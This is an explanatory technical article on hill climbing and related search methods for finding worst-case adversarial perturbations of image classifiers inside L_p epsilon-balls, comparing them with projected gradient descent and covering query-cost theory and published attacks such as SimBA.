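# Hill climbing for worst-case perturbations inside an L_p epsilon-ball

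## The epsilon-ball, the worst case and hill climbing

Hill climbing is a trial-and-error optimisation method. A program starts from a candidate solution, makes a small change, keeps it only if the result is better, and repeats. Researchers who study neural network robustness use it to look for the small change to an input that most degrades a network's output. Their usual test case is an image classifier, a network that takes the brightness values of a picture and returns a score for each of several classes, such as "cat" or "truck".

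Since 2013 researchers have known about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make an image classifier give the wrong class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that after a decade of work neural networks remain nowhere near as robust as human vision. How badly a particular network can fail on a particular image is the maximum error that any small change can cause, so measuring it requires a definition of "small".

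### Three ways to measure a perturbation

Write x for the original input, a list of d numbers, and δ for the perturbation, the list of d numbers that an attacker adds to it. The network then receives x + δ. A norm turns δ into a single number, its size. The L_p norms all follow one formula,

‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p),

and most of the literature uses p = 1, p = 2 or the limit as p grows without end, which picks out the largest entry. For the four-number perturbation δ = (0.01, −0.05, 0.07, 0.05) they come out as follows.

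| Norm | What it measures | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | total change | 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.07 + 0.05 | 0.18 |
| L2 | ordinary straight-line length | √(0.0001 + 0.0025 + 0.0049 + 0.0025) | 0.10 |
| L∞ | largest single change | max(0.01, 0.05, 0.07, 0.05) | 0.07 |

The epsilon-ball is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x in the chosen norm. With ε = 0.08, the perturbation above lies inside the L∞ ball but outside the L1 and L2 balls. Only the L2 ball is round. The L∞ ball is a cube because each number can change by up to ε independently of the others. The L1 ball limits only the total size of the changes, so a few of them can be large.

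Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, give the usual radii for CIFAR-10 as 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞, with each brightness value on a scale from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each. An image has a separate worst case for each norm because the three balls contain different perturbations. For example, a corner of the L∞ ball, where all 3,072 numbers have moved by exactly 8/255, has an L2 length of about 1.74 and an L1 size of about 96, so it lies far outside the other two balls.

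Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a rigorous justification of the usual L∞ radius, found none, and suspected that the choice is purely empirical. The norms define the ball precisely but only approximate what people perceive as similar, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) remark in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no distance metric measures this perfectly.

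### The problem to solve

What the attacker tries to raise is the attack objective:

g(x + δ) = (highest score of any wrong class) − (score of the true class).

Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat the scores 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for truck. The attack objective is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. If a perturbation moves the scores to 0.42, 0.48 and 0.10, the objective is 0.06, and any value above zero means that the network now misclassifies the picture. (Some papers flip the sign and minimise. Nothing else changes.)

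The worst case is then the solution of

maximise g(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε and x + δ in [0, 1]^d.

The last condition keeps the result a valid image, since no pixel can be darker than black or brighter than white. Checking every point is infeasible, because even one small greyscale image of a handwritten digit has more than 10^200 neighbours, according to Mu and Lim's *Get Global Guarantees* (2025). The objective also has more than one peak, so an uphill path may not reach the highest. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026), like many other papers, therefore calls the exact optimum very difficult to find, and it treats gradient methods as approximations to it.

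### Back into the ball

A search that moves at random will keep stepping outside the ball. The standard way to bring it back is projection, which replaces a point outside the ball with the nearest point inside it. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) collect the projection formulas in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*.

For L2, if ‖δ‖₂ exceeds ε, the attacker multiplies every entry by ε/‖δ‖₂, which shortens the perturbation without changing its direction. The example perturbation has length 0.10, so rescaling it to fit a ball of radius 0.05 halves every entry, giving (0.005, −0.025, 0.035, 0.025).

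For L∞, the attacker clips the perturbation by setting any entry above ε to ε and any entry below −ε to −ε. With the same radius of 0.05, the example becomes (0.01, −0.05, 0.05, 0.05). Only the third entry changes, but this also changes the perturbation's direction.

For L1, the attacker shrinks all entries towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero, and uses a sorting procedure to find the amount that makes their absolute values sum to ε. For a radius of 0.11, the amount is 0.02 and the result is (0, −0.03, 0.05, 0.03).

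The perturbed input must also stay within the valid range, so a pixel at 0.98 can rise by only 0.02, even if ε is larger. Under L∞, each entry of δ has its own permitted interval, from max(−ε, −xᵢ) to min(ε, 1 − xᵢ), and Liang and colleagues prove that clipping to the ball and to the range, in either order, gives the nearest valid point. Under L2, rescaling and clipping in sequence always gives a valid point, but generally not the nearest one. Under L1, Croce and Hein show that projecting onto the ball and then clipping to the range tends to give a point too close to x, which leaves part of the radius unused. In almost all their comparisons, gradient attacks did better with the exact projection. A hill climber can use an inexact projection because it needs only a valid point to try, but the unused radius is still a disadvantage.

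### The basic hill climber

With an objective and a projection in hand, the procedure is short.

1. **Start.** Choose a first perturbation δ in the ball, for instance a random one. Run the network on x + δ and record the attack objective.
2. **Propose.** Draw a random direction u and form a candidate δ′ = δ + μu, where μ is the step size.
3. **Project.** Bring δ′ back into the ball and the valid range.
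4. **Query.** Run the network once on x + δ′ and compute the attack objective.
5. **Accept or reject.** If the new value is higher than the recorded one, δ′ replaces δ and the new value becomes the record. Otherwise δ stays as it was.
6. **Stop** when the allowance of queries runs out, or earlier if the goal is met. If neither has happened, go back to step 2.
7. **Restart** from a new random point if there are queries to spare, and keep the best result of all the runs.

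Apart from the restart, this is the scheme from *Square Attack* (2019) by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues. They call it random search, as much of this literature does, and trace it to Rastrigin (1963). *Superpixel Attack* (2025), for example, still uses the rule. Each step flips the sign of the perturbation over one region of the image and keeps the flip if the loss improves on the best so far.

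Suppose the recorded objective is −0.30. The first candidate gives −0.34, so the attacker discards it. The second gives −0.21, so the attacker keeps it, and later candidates must exceed −0.21. The recorded objective never falls, and each proposal takes one query, whether or not it succeeds. These queries account for nearly all of the running time, and the number a climb needs can grow with the number of input values.

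The goal in step 6 determines when the search should stop. Andriushchenko and colleagues stop as soon as the network misclassifies, to use as few queries as possible. This is enough to show that a damaging perturbation exists, but not to find the worst one, since a run that stops at 0.01 might have climbed much higher. Finding the maximum requires continuing the search past zero.

The order of steps 3 and 4 also matters. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same "random-search (hill-climbing)" rule, but its equations apply the accept test to the candidate before projecting it. Taken literally, that version can accept a candidate for its value outside the ball and then move it to a point inside where the objective is lower than before the step. Projecting first avoids this because the test then compares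 only values at admissible inputs.

The main choice the recipe leaves open is the proposal distribution, the rule for drawing u. Rastrigin's original scheme drew a point uniformly from a sphere of fixed radius around the current point, while others change a single pixel or a block of pixels. Most variants of the method differ mainly in this rule, and most of the gains in speed have come from changing it. The step size is also left open. Large steps make faster progress early on but mostly fail near a peak, where small steps still find improvements, so a common compromise is to start with large steps and shrink them.

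A smaller problem is that the test in step 5 is strict, so an equal value counts as a failure. If the scores are rounded to two decimals, many small changes will leave the objective unchanged, and the search will reject them all. Accepting ties lets it move across flat regions, though some of those moves will make no progress.

Hill climbing is different from independent random sampling, although the name "random search", which is used for hill climbing here, means independent sampling in other parts of machine learning. A sampler draws, say, a thousand unrelated points from the ball, queries each and reports the best, so a good draw has no effect on later ones. A hill climber makes each new attempt by changing the best point found so far. This can make a large difference. Suppose each of twenty input values can move up or down by ε, only one direction does damage for each value, and the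 values don't interact. A random draw gets all twenty right about once in a million attempts, while a climber that flips one value at a time and keeps the improvements finishes after twenty flips. Inputs to real networks do interact, which makes the search harder, but getting some of the values right usually still helps.

### Projected gradient descent, and who can use it

The main rival of hill climbing is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack for the L∞ ball. Written for the attack objective, its update is

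δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(∇g(x + δ))),

where Π is the projection, α the step size and ∇g the gradient, the list of rates at which g changes as each input value rises. Every entry of δ moves by α in whichever direction raises the objective locally, and the projection then returns the result to the ball. (Mądry and colleagues climb a related loss, the cross-entropy, rather than g itself. In the L2 version the gradient divided by its own length takes the place of the sign.) Despite the word "descent", the attacker is going up.

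PGD uses the same projection as the hill climber, but it also needs the gradient. Computing the gradient takes a backward pass, which requires access to the weights and a differentiable network. The gradient gives a useful direction for all d input values at once, whereas a hill-climbing step shows only whether one random change helped. The basic PGD update has no accept test, so it takes the step whether or not the objective ends up higher. *Stop Walking in Circles!* (2025) notes that strong PGD attacks may need thousands of iterations to estimate robustness accurately.

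An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs, as a customer of an online service does, usually with a limit on the number of queries. Javeri and colleagues divide black-box access into score-based access, where the service returns probabilities or raw scores, and decision-based access, where it returns only the winning label. The hill climber above needs scores, because with labels alone all candidates would tie until one succeeded.

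An attacker with only black-box access can still estimate a gradient by nudging one input value at a time, querying the network, and dividing the change in the objective by the size of the nudge. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) counts 268,204 queries for a single gradient of Inception v3, an image classifier with 268,203 input values. It also shows that a rough estimate can be enough. In its L∞ experiments, with the correct sign for a random 20% of the values and random signs for the rest, a single step made the network misclassify more than 60% of images. Later attacks therefore estimate the gradient from far fewer queries. Hill climbing compares values of the objective directly, without estimating a gradient. People with full white-box access still use it because some networks have gradient masking, where the gradients fail to point towards damaging perturbations that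 exist.

Wilkinson and Anley, in *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, use "hill-climbing algorithms" to describe earlier attacks that followed gradients. The usage is understandable, because PGD also climbs the loss, but here the term covers only search without gradients.

### What a search can prove

Suppose a search ends with a perturbation whose attack objective is 0.06. Anyone can check the result by measuring the perturbation's norm, confirming that the pixels are valid and running the network once. The worst case in that ball is then at least 0.06, however the attacker found the perturbation. If the search instead ends at −0.05, it shows only that the worst case is at least −0.05. This doesn't establish whether a damaging perturbation exists, because it is true both of a network that no perturbation in the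 ball can fool and of one that fails badly at a point the search never visited.

The same asymmetry applies to robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly after an attack has searched the ball around each. If a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack finds damaging perturbations for 400 of those 900, the measured robust accuracy is 50%. The true figure, measured with an attack that always finds a damaging perturbation when one exists, may be lower but cannot be higher. Salvatore and colleagues therefore describe such measurements as upper bounds, since someone may discover a stronger attack. Mu and Lim add that ranking networks by measured robust accuracy may not reproduce their true order, because the measurement depends on the attack.

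Defensive distillation shows how far off a bound of this kind can be. The method retrains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier copy, and at first it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Those attacks failed because they were weak. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner built stronger ones and found adversarial examples for every image they tried on the distilled networks.

Restarts and a variety of methods help, and a network that has withstood many strong and dissimilar searches deserves more confidence than one that has withstood a single weak one, but this is not proof that the network is robust. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from a great many random points and kept arriving at similar values, yet conceded that isolated maxima with much higher values might still exist. Ruling them out takes a certified bound, a proved limit that no perturbation in the ball can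 exceed. Such bounds are much harder to obtain than attacks. Without one, it is sensible to report a failed attack together with the search procedure that produced it, as *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) recommends for attacks on text. For a hill climber, that means reporting at least the proposal distribution, step sizes, number of queries and number of restarts.

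## A linear model, where the exact worst case is known

The worst-case perturbation of a linear model has a short formula, unlike that of most networks. An attacker can therefore run a hill climber, compare its result with the exact answer and count the queries it used.

A linear model multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, giving w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d. Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the output by w·δ, whatever the original input was. A two-class classifier with linear scores also fits this form, because its attack objective is one score minus the other, so w is the difference between the two classes' weights.

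### The dual norm

The largest possible rise depends on the shape of the ball.

In the L∞ ball, the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately. The term wᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ = ε·sign(wᵢ), where it equals ε|wᵢ|. The largest possible sum is therefore ε‖w‖₁, reached at the corner δ = ε·sign(w).

In the L2 ball, w·δ equals ‖w‖₂ times ‖δ‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between them. The attacker maximizes this by pointing δ along w with length ε, which gives ε‖w‖₂.

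In the L1 ball, each unit of change to input i gives a rise of |wᵢ|. The attacker should therefore put the entire change, of size ε, on the input with the largest absolute weight, which gives a rise of ε‖w‖∞.

All three results follow one rule:

largest rise over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε = ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm ‖·‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 (with 1/∞ counted as 0), is called the dual of ‖·‖_p. By Hölder's inequality, w·δ never exceeds ‖w‖_q‖δ‖_p, and for every w some δ reaches that limit. For w = (3, −1, 0.5, −2) and ε = 0.1, the rule gives the following:

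| Ball | Dual norm of w | Worst perturbation | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 3 + 1 + 0.5 + 2 = 6.5 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.65 |
| L2 | √(9 + 1 + 0.25 + 4) ≈ 3.77 | (0.079, −0.026, 0.013, −0.053) | about 0.377 |
| L1 | 3 | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.3 |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the L∞ formula to explain why adversarial examples exist. Many tiny changes to the inputs can add up to a large change in the output. If the weights average 0.01 in absolute value, an L∞ perturbation of 8/255 can raise the output by about 0.96 with 3,072 inputs and by about 47 with 150,528. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) with proposing that real networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave almost linearly.

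### Five queries to the maximum

Suppose a hill climber searches the corners of the L∞ ball for the same four weights. It starts with every input lowered by 0.1 and tries flipping one sign at a time, from left to right.

| Query | Signs of δ | Rise | Accept test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − − − − | −0.05 | start |
| 2 | + − − − | 0.55 | keep |
| 3 | + + − − | 0.35 | reject |
| 4 | + − + − | 0.65 | keep |
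| 5 | + − + + | 0.25 | reject |

After five queries the climber has reached 0.65, the exact maximum. Flipping coordinate i moves the output up or down by exactly 2ε|wᵢ|, whatever the other signs are, so the climber never has to revisit a coordinate, and one pass in any order finds the maximum from any starting corner. There are no false peaks, because every corner except the best has a neighbour with a higher output (or an equal one, if a weight is zero).

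With three or more classes, this is no longer guaranteed. The attack objective is then the largest of several linear functions, one for each wrong class. The exact worst case is still easy to compute by applying the formula to each wrong class and taking the highest result. But hill climbing can stop at the best corner for "dog" because every single flip lowers the objective, even though the objective is higher at the best corner for "truck".

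The more serious difficulty is the number of queries. One pass takes d + 1 queries, or 3,073 for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,529 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. A climber that picks coordinates at random, with repeats, needs more. Starting from a random corner of the CIFAR-10 ball, it takes about 24,000 queries on average to correct the last wrong sign, though the first 3,072 close about 63% of the initial gap to the worst case.

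An attacker with white-box access does not need to search, since the gradient of w·x is w, which gives every sign at once. *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (Nesterov, 2011) cites a result from the early 1980s that computing all the partial derivatives of a function takes at most four times as much work as computing its value. On a CIFAR-10 image, the gradient therefore takes at most about as much work as four queries, while the climber needs 3,073.

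### Why the cost grows with dimension

A hill climber can also propose steps in random directions instead of flipping coordinates. Suppose it starts at the centre of the L2 ball and tries a step of length η in a random direction.

In high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one. The cosine of the angle between the step and w has an average size of about √(2/(πd)), which is 0.014 for d = 3,072. Half of the steps also point downhill, and the accept test throws those away. The expected gain per query is therefore about

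η‖w‖₂ / √(2πd),

whereas a gradient step of the same length gains η‖w‖₂. The ratio between them is √(2πd), or about 139 for d = 3,072 and 970 for d = 150,528. Counting the gradient as four queries still leaves it about 35 times as productive on the smaller image. (Random noise without an accept test does worse still, since its average gain is zero.)

This ratio grows only with the square root of d, yet the number of queries needed to reach a given share of the maximum grows with d itself. The reason is that accepted steps go mostly sideways, and sideways movement uses up the radius of the ball. After N queries the climber has accepted about N/2 steps. Their useful parts all point along w and add up to Nη/√(2πd). The sideways parts point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, but still leave a length of about η√(N/2). If the attacker chooses η so that the perturbation just reaches the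 boundary at the last query, the share of the maximum obtained is about

√(N / (N + πd)).

For d = 3,072, a hundred queries reach 10% of the maximum, about 3,200 reach half and about 41,000 reach 90%. The share depends only on N/d, so doubling d doubles the number of queries needed to reach the same share.

A better method can lower these figures, but they will still depend on d. Each query returns one number, so k queries measure w along at most k directions. If w is equally likely to point in any direction, those k directions contain on average k/d of its squared length, and the best perturbation built from them reaches roughly √(k/d) of the maximum. Reaching half of the maximum therefore takes about d/4 queries, or 768 for a CIFAR-10 image. To do better, an attacker must know something about w in advance. Proposals designed for images use such knowledge, which is how the attack by Andriushchenko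 and colleagues can succeed with far fewer than d queries.

The boundary of the L2 ball also limits the step length. A climber that continues at the boundary has to rescale every candidate to length ε, which cancels part of the gain. The loss grows with the square of the step length, while the gain grows only in proportion to it, so long steps usually fail. With d = 3,072 and a perturbation at 45 degrees to w, a step of length ε/28 succeeds about one time in six, and a step twice as long succeeds about one time in 44. The usable step length shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

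### From linear to smooth functions

Mathematicians have proved that the same dependence on dimension holds well beyond linear functions. Their theorems are about minimising a function, and most don't restrict the search to a ball. They rely on three properties. A function is smooth if its gradient changes at no more than a fixed rate. It is convex if it is bowl-shaped, so that any local minimum is the global one, and strongly convex if the bowl also curves upwards at no less than a fixed rate.

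Nesterov's method evaluates the function at the current point and at a random point nearby, then moves along the line between them by an amount proportional to the difference in value. It is related to hill climbing but isn't an instance of it, because it has no accept test. Nesterov proved that it usually needs at most d times as many iterations as an ordinary gradient method; the journal version is Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017). Experiments on a quadratic test function roughly matched this bound. To reach the finest accuracy tested for the simple version, the random method needed about 31,000d steps, compared with 7,654 for the gradient method. Nesterov thought the extra factor of four came from a cautious choice of step size.

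*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) studies noisy convex functions whose values the optimiser sees at two points per round, both affected by the same noise. The error after a given number of rounds is about √d times what noisy gradients would allow, and no method restricted to such values can do substantially better. Because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, matching the accuracy of noisy gradients takes about d times as many rounds. The proof of this limit uses linear functions with random weights, minimised over L_q balls, so the penalty already appears in a noisy version of the model above. The penalty shrinks to √(d/m) with m values per round, and disappears once m approaches d, when there are enough values to reconstruct the whole gradient.

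The Stochastic Three Points method comes much closer to hill climbing. Bergou, Gorbunov and Richtárik (2019), in *Stochastic Three Points Method for Unconstrained Smooth Minimization*, draw a random direction s, compare the current point with a step of length α along s and a step of the same length the other way, and keep the best of the three. For a smooth function f they prove that the expected value after one iteration is at most

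f(x) − μα‖∇f(x)‖ + (L/2)α²,

where L is the limit on how fast the gradient changes and μ measures how well the random directions line up with the gradient on average. The middle term is the gain found in the linear case. The last is the price of curvature, which makes long steps fail just as the boundary of the L2 ball does. For directions drawn uniformly from a sphere, Bergou and colleagues give μ as about 1/√(2πd). That is the gain from trying one side only. Trying both sides doubles it to √(2/(πd)), the value they give for Gaussian directions, at the cost of a second query. The slip does not change how the cost depends on d.

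*Gradientless Descent* (Golovin, Karro and colleagues, 2019) presents a form of hill climbing in which each round tries a range of step lengths and moves to the best candidate if it beats the current point. The method only compares function values, so it takes the same path on any increasing transformation of the function. In a two-class attack, for instance, hill climbing on the difference between raw scores gives the same perturbation as hill climbing on the difference between the probabilities computed from them, apart from rounding. The method's convergence theorem therefore covers every increasing transformation of a smooth, strongly convex function, including many that are not convex. The condition number Q of that convex function is the ratio of its greatest curvature to its least, which is 1 for a perfectly round bowl. With the right step length, which is proportional to 1/√d, each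 sample has at least a one-in-four chance of shrinking the distance to the minimum value by a fraction 1/(5dQ).

The table gives the order of the number of iterations or evaluations that each method needs to come within a tolerance τ.

| Work | What each step uses | Assumptions | Order of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesterov | difference between two values | smooth, convex | d/τ |
| Duchi and colleagues | two values with the same noise | convex | d/τ² |
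| Bergou and colleagues | best of three points | smooth | d/τ² |
| | | smooth, convex | d/τ |
| | | smooth, strongly convex | d·log(1/τ) |
| Golovin and colleagues | comparisons | increasing transformation of a smooth, strongly convex function | dQ·log(1/τ), with further logarithmic factors |

The tolerance measures different things in different rows. For Golovin and colleagues it is the distance to the minimiser. For functions that are only smooth, the row closest to a neural network, it is the length of the gradient, so the climber is guaranteed only to pass through a nearly flat point, which may be a poor local optimum. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove the same kind of result for networks with smooth activation functions, again without the constraint of the ball. Their proof covers a variant of the attack that draws the signs of the changes independently, and in their tests that variant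 did worse than the one they recommend.

The guaranteed rates can also be slow. For d = 3,072 and a round bowl, the one-in-four guarantee of Gradientless Descent implies that halving the gap between the current value and the minimum takes about 43,000 samples. The method may do better in practice, but its scaling with d can't be much better. Golovin and colleagues prove that if the proposals favour no direction, there are starting points from which a sample almost never makes relative progress of more than about 1/(dQ), up to a logarithmic factor.

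The paper also shows that if the function varies only within some k-dimensional subspace of the inputs, the number of queries falls, with k·log d replacing d, even when the subspace is unknown. A small additional term that depends on all the inputs does not affect this until the gap between the current value and the minimum is about as large as that term. This may partly explain why attacks on real images need fewer queries than the linear example suggests, although the theorem does not show that image classifiers have such a structure.

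### How nearly linear trained networks are

A trained network is not linear, but inside a small enough ball it may come close. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measures this by the largest error γ that the linear approximation makes anywhere in the ball. If ℓ is the loss being climbed, no perturbation changes it by more than |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ. Together with the dual norm this puts the largest rise in the loss between

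ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖_q − γ and ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖_q + γ.

When γ is small compared with the first term, a single gradient nearly determines the worst case. But finding γ also requires maximising over the ball. The paper used 50 steps of PGD to do this, which may underestimate γ, so the interval is not a certified bound.

γ depends heavily on training. In the 2019 experiments it fell as the networks trained against stronger attacks. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) measured how far a network's internal features departed from the linear prediction as the input moved away from an image in random and adversarial directions. For adversarially trained networks, the prediction stayed good throughout the ball used in training, even in the adversarial direction. Normally trained networks departed from it much more. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input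 Gradients* (2024) found a similar contrast on 10,000 ImageNet photographs at an L∞ radius of 4/255, where the linearity error of two robust models was about a hundredth of a normally trained model's. That test used random perturbations, so it is weaker evidence about the damaging directions an attacker looks for.

The strongest evidence against the linear picture comes from *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). Many networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so they consist of many linear pieces joined together. The paper computed exactly where the pieces begin and end along lines starting from test images. Even small perturbations crossed many pieces, and perturbations in the direction given by the signs of the gradient tended to cross more than random ones did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation, which it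 takes to require that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie on the same piece. An attacker needs less than that, because the dual-norm formula would still be accurate if a path crossed hundreds of pieces whose slopes barely differed. But with so many crossings, the formula's accuracy can't be assumed, particularly on normally trained networks.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves that if a network has random weights, fixed depth and no layer that is too narrow, its gradient hardly changes over a fairly large ball, despite the many boundaries between the network's linear pieces. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) extends the argument to random convolutional networks with smooth activations. With a probability of at least 95%, a single gradient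 step flips the sign of the output, and for typical inputs the step's L2 length is of the order of ‖x‖₂/√d. A linear model with random weights gives the same figure, because its output is typically about ‖w‖₂‖x‖₂/√d, and dividing by the slope ‖w‖₂ gives the distance to the nearest point where the output is zero. For a CIFAR-10 image, ‖x‖₂/√d is about 2% of the image's L2 length.

Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks stay this linear once trained. Tiana C. (2026) gives a partial answer in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, using a linear approximation to compute adversarial examples directly from a trained network's weights. The method applies to perturbations with a small L2 norm relative to the input, where the network is approximately linear, so it does not cover larger balls.

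When the model is not linear, a hill climber is no longer guaranteed to find the worst case. Suppose the input has only two coordinates, and the rise at the ball's corners is 0.5 at (−, −), 0.1 at (+, +) and −0.3 at the other two. A climber at (+, +) that flips one sign at a time stops there, because either flip lowers the rise to −0.3. PGD may stop there too, because the gradient at that corner can point outwards in both coordinates. There is also no general formula for the exact worst case. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes, citing a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues, that finding it is NP-complete for networks made of linear pieces. This means that no known algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

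The linear example therefore applies best to adversarially trained networks attacked within their training radius. There, a gradient should come close to the worst case using a few queries, while a hill climber that uses no prior information about images would need thousands to do as well. A single gradient is less reliable on normally trained networks. This affects PGD and hill climbing less because they re-evaluate the network at every step.

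## Changing one pixel or one direction at a time

Several published attacks work much like the climber that flipped one sign at a time on the linear model. They build a perturbation from small pieces, each a single pixel or a fixed pattern. They differ mainly in how they choose the next piece and whether they can return to an earlier one.

### Greedy local search

In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) began by changing one random pixel per image. At their strongest setting, almost 80% of the pixels they tried in CIFAR-10 images caused a misclassification when changed alone. But that setting pushed the pixel's value far outside the valid range, so the result was no longer a real image. Their main attack is a greedy local search that works in rounds. It changes more pixels but keeps all their values valid.

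1. **Choose candidates.** The first round uses a random 10% of the pixels. Later rounds use the pixels in small squares around those just changed.
2. **Score them.** For each candidate, the attacker pushes that pixel alone to a test value, queries the network and notes the probability of the true class.
3. **Perturb.** The attacker changes the five pixels whose tests lowered this probability most.
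4. **Check.** If the network still classifies the image correctly, another round begins, up to a limit of 150. A changed pixel sits out the next 30 rounds.

(The published pseudocode sorts the candidates the wrong way round and would pick the least useful pixels, but the text makes the intention clear.)

To change a pixel in step 3, the attacker multiplies its colour values by 1.5 and wraps any result outside the valid range round to the other end. If values run from −1 to 1, 0.4 becomes 0.6, but 0.8 becomes 1.2, from which the attacker subtracts the width of the range to get −0.8. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, a later version of the paper, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan justify wrapping on the grounds that it keeps values closer to the originals "in absolute sense". In this example the magnitude is closer, but the pixel has moved by 1.6, whereas clipping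 it to 1 would have moved it by only 0.2. The attack therefore doesn't stay within a small L∞ ball, though it changes at most 750 pixels.

The attacker tests pixels one by one, then changes five together by a different amount from the one tested, and sometimes in the opposite direction. This isn't quite hill climbing either, because the attacker doesn't check whether the combined change helped before keeping it.

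Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan compared the search with the fast gradient sign method, which takes one fixed-size step in the direction given by the signs of the gradient. The table shows some of their results as the percentage of test images misclassified. Network-in-Network and VGG are image classifiers, and batch normalisation is a layer that rescales a network's internal values.

| Images and network | No attack | Gradient sign | Local search |
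|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network, batch normalisation | 11.65 | 70.69 | 97.63 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, batch normalisation | 11.62 | 11.62 | 97.51 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, no batch normalisation | 19.79 | 90.93 | 97.98 |
| STL10 (96 × 96 photographs), VGG, no batch normalisation | 43.91 | 91.36 | 59.38 |
| ImageNet, VGG CNN-S | 58.27 | 85.51 | 93.59 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 46.40 | 85.05 | 72.07 |

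The local search did better than the gradient method in most comparisons, usually while changing less than 6% of the pixels, but it was slower. On CIFAR-10 with Network-in-Network and batch normalisation, a successful attack took 0.68 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for the gradient method. The local search did clearly worse on some of the larger images, where 750 pixels are a small fraction of the total.

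These results don't show that local search finds worse perturbations than a gradient attack within the same ball, because the gradient method changed every value by the same small amount, while the search changed a few pixels by a large amount. The gradient method also took only one step, which makes it much weaker than PGD. On one VGG network it failed on every image, which suggests a problem with the attack rather than a robust network.

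The search recovered some of the information in the network's gradient. On ImageNet, more than 23% of the pixels it chose were among the 10% to which the true-class probability was most sensitive, as measured by the gradient. Random choice would give about 10%.

### SimBA and its norm bound

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) proposed SimBA, a simpler method with a real accept test. The attacker first fixes an orthonormal basis, a set of mutually perpendicular directions of length 1. In the simplest version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. With step size μ, the attack runs as follows.

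1. Start from δ = 0, query the network and record the true-class probability.
2. Draw a random direction q that the attack has not yet used.
3. Query x + δ + μq. If the probability is lower than the recorded one, add μq to δ and update the record.
4. If not, query x + δ − μq and apply the same test.
5. If neither sign helps, leave δ unchanged.
6. Stop if the network misclassifies the image or the queries run out. Otherwise return to step 2.

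Trying plus first saves queries because the attacker tries minus only when plus fails. Guo and colleagues report an average of 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, describe SimBA as an especially basic form of coordinate descent, which adjusts one variable at a time.

SimBA has no projection step, but the length of the perturbation is easy to work out. After T directions,

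δ_T = α₁q₁ + α₂q₂ + … + α_T q_T,

where each α is μ, −μ or 0. Squaring the length gives a term αₜ²‖qₜ‖² for each direction, plus cross terms that contain the products qₛ·qₜ. The cross terms are all zero because the directions are perpendicular, and each ‖qₜ‖ is 1, so

‖δ_T‖₂² = α₁² + α₂² + … + α_T² ≤ Tμ², and therefore ‖δ_T‖₂ ≤ √T · μ.

The two sides are equal if the attack accepts a step in every direction. Guo and colleagues used a step of 0.2, so 625 accepted steps give a length of √625 × 0.2 = 5. (Clipping pixels to the valid range can only shorten this.)

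An attacker who must stay inside an L2 ball of radius ε can therefore take at most (ε/μ)² accepted steps, and halving the step size allows four times as many. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5, a step size of 0.2 allows six. SimBA fooled a CIFAR-10 network on every image that Guo and colleagues tried, but its perturbations had an average L2 length of 2.04, about four times that radius.

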